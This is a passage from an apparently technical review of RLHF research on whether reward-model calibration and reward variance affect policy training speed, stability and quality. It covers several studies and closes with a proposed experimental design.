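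One part of their benchmark resembles a calibration test. It asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.6 and a wrong answer 0.9. The gap between the right answers is 0.4, which is smaller than the 0.7 gap between "green" and the wrong answer, as it should be. Doubling all the scores would double both gaps and leave the result unchanged, so the test measures the relative size of the gaps, not whether they match preference probabilities. Results on this part correlated less with best-of-N quality than results on most other parts, which is unsurprising because best-of-N selection doesn't depend on the size of the gaps.

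A second pass through the training data can make a reward model overconfident by letting it memorise labels and widen the gaps between its scores. Yet eight of the eighteen best reward models in the study had trained for two passes, and several of them worked well in PPO. This evidence is indirect, because Malik and colleagues didn't measure ECE and we can't tell how overconfident these models were.

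### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. Training speed depends on the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt.

The two bread answers show why. Let the policy write A with probability p and B otherwise, and let A score g points more than B. The reward variance is then p(1 − p)g². If the policy's only adjustable number is the log odds of A, the slope of the average score with respect to that number is p(1 − p)g.

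| Probability of A | Gap | Reward variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The slope is small if the scores barely differ or if the policy almost never writes the better answer. In general, the slope is the covariance between the score and the gradient of the response's log-probability, so it can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores times the typical length of that gradient.

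A small slope at the start might not matter if it grew quickly. The paper proves that it doesn't, because low variance also limits how fast the gradient can change. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but it applies to any reward one might want to increase, including the true reward. Since the variance also depends on the policy, one policy can train quickly and another slowly with the same reward model.

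The Princeton researchers tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and RLOO, running each condition three times. ArmoRM served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing the order of the responses. All the scores were on a common scale.

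| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, less separation | 0.111 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model, which the researchers had built to be slow, raised true quality significantly more slowly than the less accurate learned ones. In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to including the deliberately slow, perfectly accurate model. A simple average of variance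 and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

These results concern training speed, and faster training can be less stable. With the learned reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as training continued, while more accurate rewards reached a given quality with less KL divergence. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gain in the reward being optimised, but that model was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match. High variance combined with a poor ranking leads quickly to over-optimisation.

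### Better calibration can mean lower variance

Temperature scaling corrects an overconfident reward model but also reduces its reward variance. A temperature of 2 cuts the variance to a quarter and would lower the slope in the first row of the table of slopes from 0.25 to 0.125. If β stays the same, the ECE improves, learning slows, and the curves may well look steadier because the policy is moving less.

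Halving β as well restores the original best policy, and doubling the learning rate makes up for the smaller gradient. A reward model with an ECE of 20% and its recalibrated copy with an ECE of 2% could therefore produce the same training run. Without knowing β, a developer can't tell from the ECE how strongly the scores will affect the policy.

No single β can cancel miscalibration that varies between prompts. If a reward model overstates the gaps between answers only on mathematics prompts, correcting them slows learning on mathematics relative to chat. That slowdown is appropriate, because the overstated gaps were the only reason mathematics was moving faster. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards would remove the overstatement with or without this correction.

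### Studies that measure calibration and outcome

Peng's Advantage Model had a lower ECE and a better policy than the ordinary reward model, but the missing KL figures leave the cause open. Zhou and Biyik also measured both, in simulated control tasks. Their method keeps a probability distribution over reward models and updates it after each comparison. Doing this for every weight in a network would be too expensive, so it works with a small set of numbers, z, from which it reconstructs the weights as

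θ = Az + θ*,

where θ* is a trained starting point and A is a fixed matrix. The method can then draw many plausible reward models and ask the annotator about the pair whose answer should be most informative.

The method's calibration was as good as or better than that of four other Bayesian methods, but the policies trained on its rewards were only competitive. Even where calibration improved, then, there was no clear gain in the policy. This is weak evidence against a benefit in language models, because the policies learned offline, from recorded behaviour. In that setting the reward model scores a fixed set of data, whereas in RLHF the policy keeps producing new responses that may lie outside the range where the scores are accurate. In the offline experiments, good uncertainty estimates helped mainly by reducing the number of comparisons needed to train the reward model.

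*RewardUQ* examines uncertainty in language reward models more thoroughly but doesn't train a policy with them. Its reward models give each response a range as well as a score. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, each plus or minus 0.4, A's lead is between 0.7 and 2.3, and the predicted probability that people prefer A is between 67% and 91%. If people choose A only 60% of the time, the lower bound is seven points too high. The benchmark averages such errors, counting zero when the observed rate lies inside the range. A reward model could score perfectly on this measure by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the benchmark also counts how often the ranges of two responses don't overlap, and how often the reward model ranks those pairs correctly.

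Size and starting model affected the results more than the method of estimating uncertainty did. In Malik's experiments, the starting model also affected how well PPO worked. ECE and PPO results could therefore be correlated across public reward models only because both depend on the starting model.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) feeds a reward model's uncertainty estimates into a modified GRPO. To evaluate the reward model, it sorts test examples by estimated uncertainty and measures the prediction error on the more certain half. This tests whether lower uncertainty goes with lower error, but not whether the estimates are the right size, since doubling all of them would leave the same examples in that half. And because the modified GRPO uses the uncertainty to change the updates, if it trains more steadily than ordinary GRPO, the cause could just as easily be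 gentler updates as better estimates.

### A null result with measured rewards

In *RewardUQ* and the other studies above, the reward is an estimate of what people want. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast programs, using a reward that comes from running the code. Because this reward doesn't involve preferences, the results are relevant to the scale of rewards in general, not to reward-model calibration.

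They first added average running time to a reward for passing the tests. They counted a program as a success if it was correct and ranked among the fastest 30% of human submissions. The success rate on a single attempt rose by only 0.6 percentage points, no matter how they mapped running times to rewards.

Noisy measurements caused the problem. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so small delays could hide real differences in speed. When the researchers reran unchanged code on the training machines, its ranking against human solutions moved by 41 percentile points on average. No choice of scale can correct for this much noise, so the null result doesn't show that scale is unimportant when the signal is good. With slower tests, isolated machines, a redesigned reward and an adapted GRPO, the 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on the same criterion rose from 13.7% to 30.9%.

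Before training, Chambon and colleagues also simulated each reward design on human solutions of known quality and plotted pass rate against quality. The plot resembles a reliability diagram, and the curve's distance from the diagonal had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the results of the later training runs. A measure of whether the curve kept rising did nearly as well, at 0.79. For best-of-N, Gui and colleagues likewise found that their tail statistic predicted failures about as well as rank accuracy did.

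### A comparison that would isolate calibration

A decisive test would compare training on two versions of one reward model's scores that rank the responses to each prompt identically. One version would be well calibrated in every domain, and the other would overstate the gaps between scores in some domains and understate them in others. Rescaling the scores for all prompts by a single temperature would not be enough, since retuning β can cancel it. The training algorithm would have to respond to the size of the gaps, which rules out DPO on ranked pairs and makes GRPO a poor choice.

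The researchers would need to run each version at several values of β to compare policies at equal KL divergence. They should report the divergence by domain as well as on average.

The number of seeds needed depends on the outcome being measured. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, four or five runs of each version would usually reveal a two-point difference. To reliably distinguish a 10% chance of collapse from a 30% chance, researchers would need about 60 runs of each version. They could test stability with fewer runs by using continuous measures, such as swings in KL divergence or the drop from the best checkpoint to the last.

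The judge should be independent of the reward model. People or a judge with different training data should also label new pairs of responses from the policy at several checkpoints. Without those labels, the study would test only whether the reward model was calibrated at the start. Bai and colleagues found that calibration gets worse at high scores, and training moves the policy toward those scores.

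The table shows how far some existing studies meet these conditions.

| Study | Same order, different gaps | Several β or equal KL | Separate judge | Calibration measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | No | No | GPT-4 | Before training |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | PaLM 2 | No |
| Fu and colleagues | Yes | Partly | DeepSeek-V3 | Forecasts against the judge's win rates |
| *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* | Yes, for one pair of rewards | Compares KL | No, simulated true reward | No |
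| Frick and colleagues | No | No | Human voters | Brier score for rankings of models |
| Malik and colleagues | No | Two values of β for some | Benchmark tasks | No |

Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid experiment comes closest to meeting the first two conditions, but it was designed to flatten the top of the scale, not to match preference rates. The Princeton study adds three runs per experimental condition. For the last condition, the best example is the summarisation experiment with gradient penalties, which tracked the reward model's loss on newly labelled pairs. That experiment varied the restraint on the policy and kept the reward model fixed, so a test of calibration would have to vary the reward model and keep the restraint fixed.
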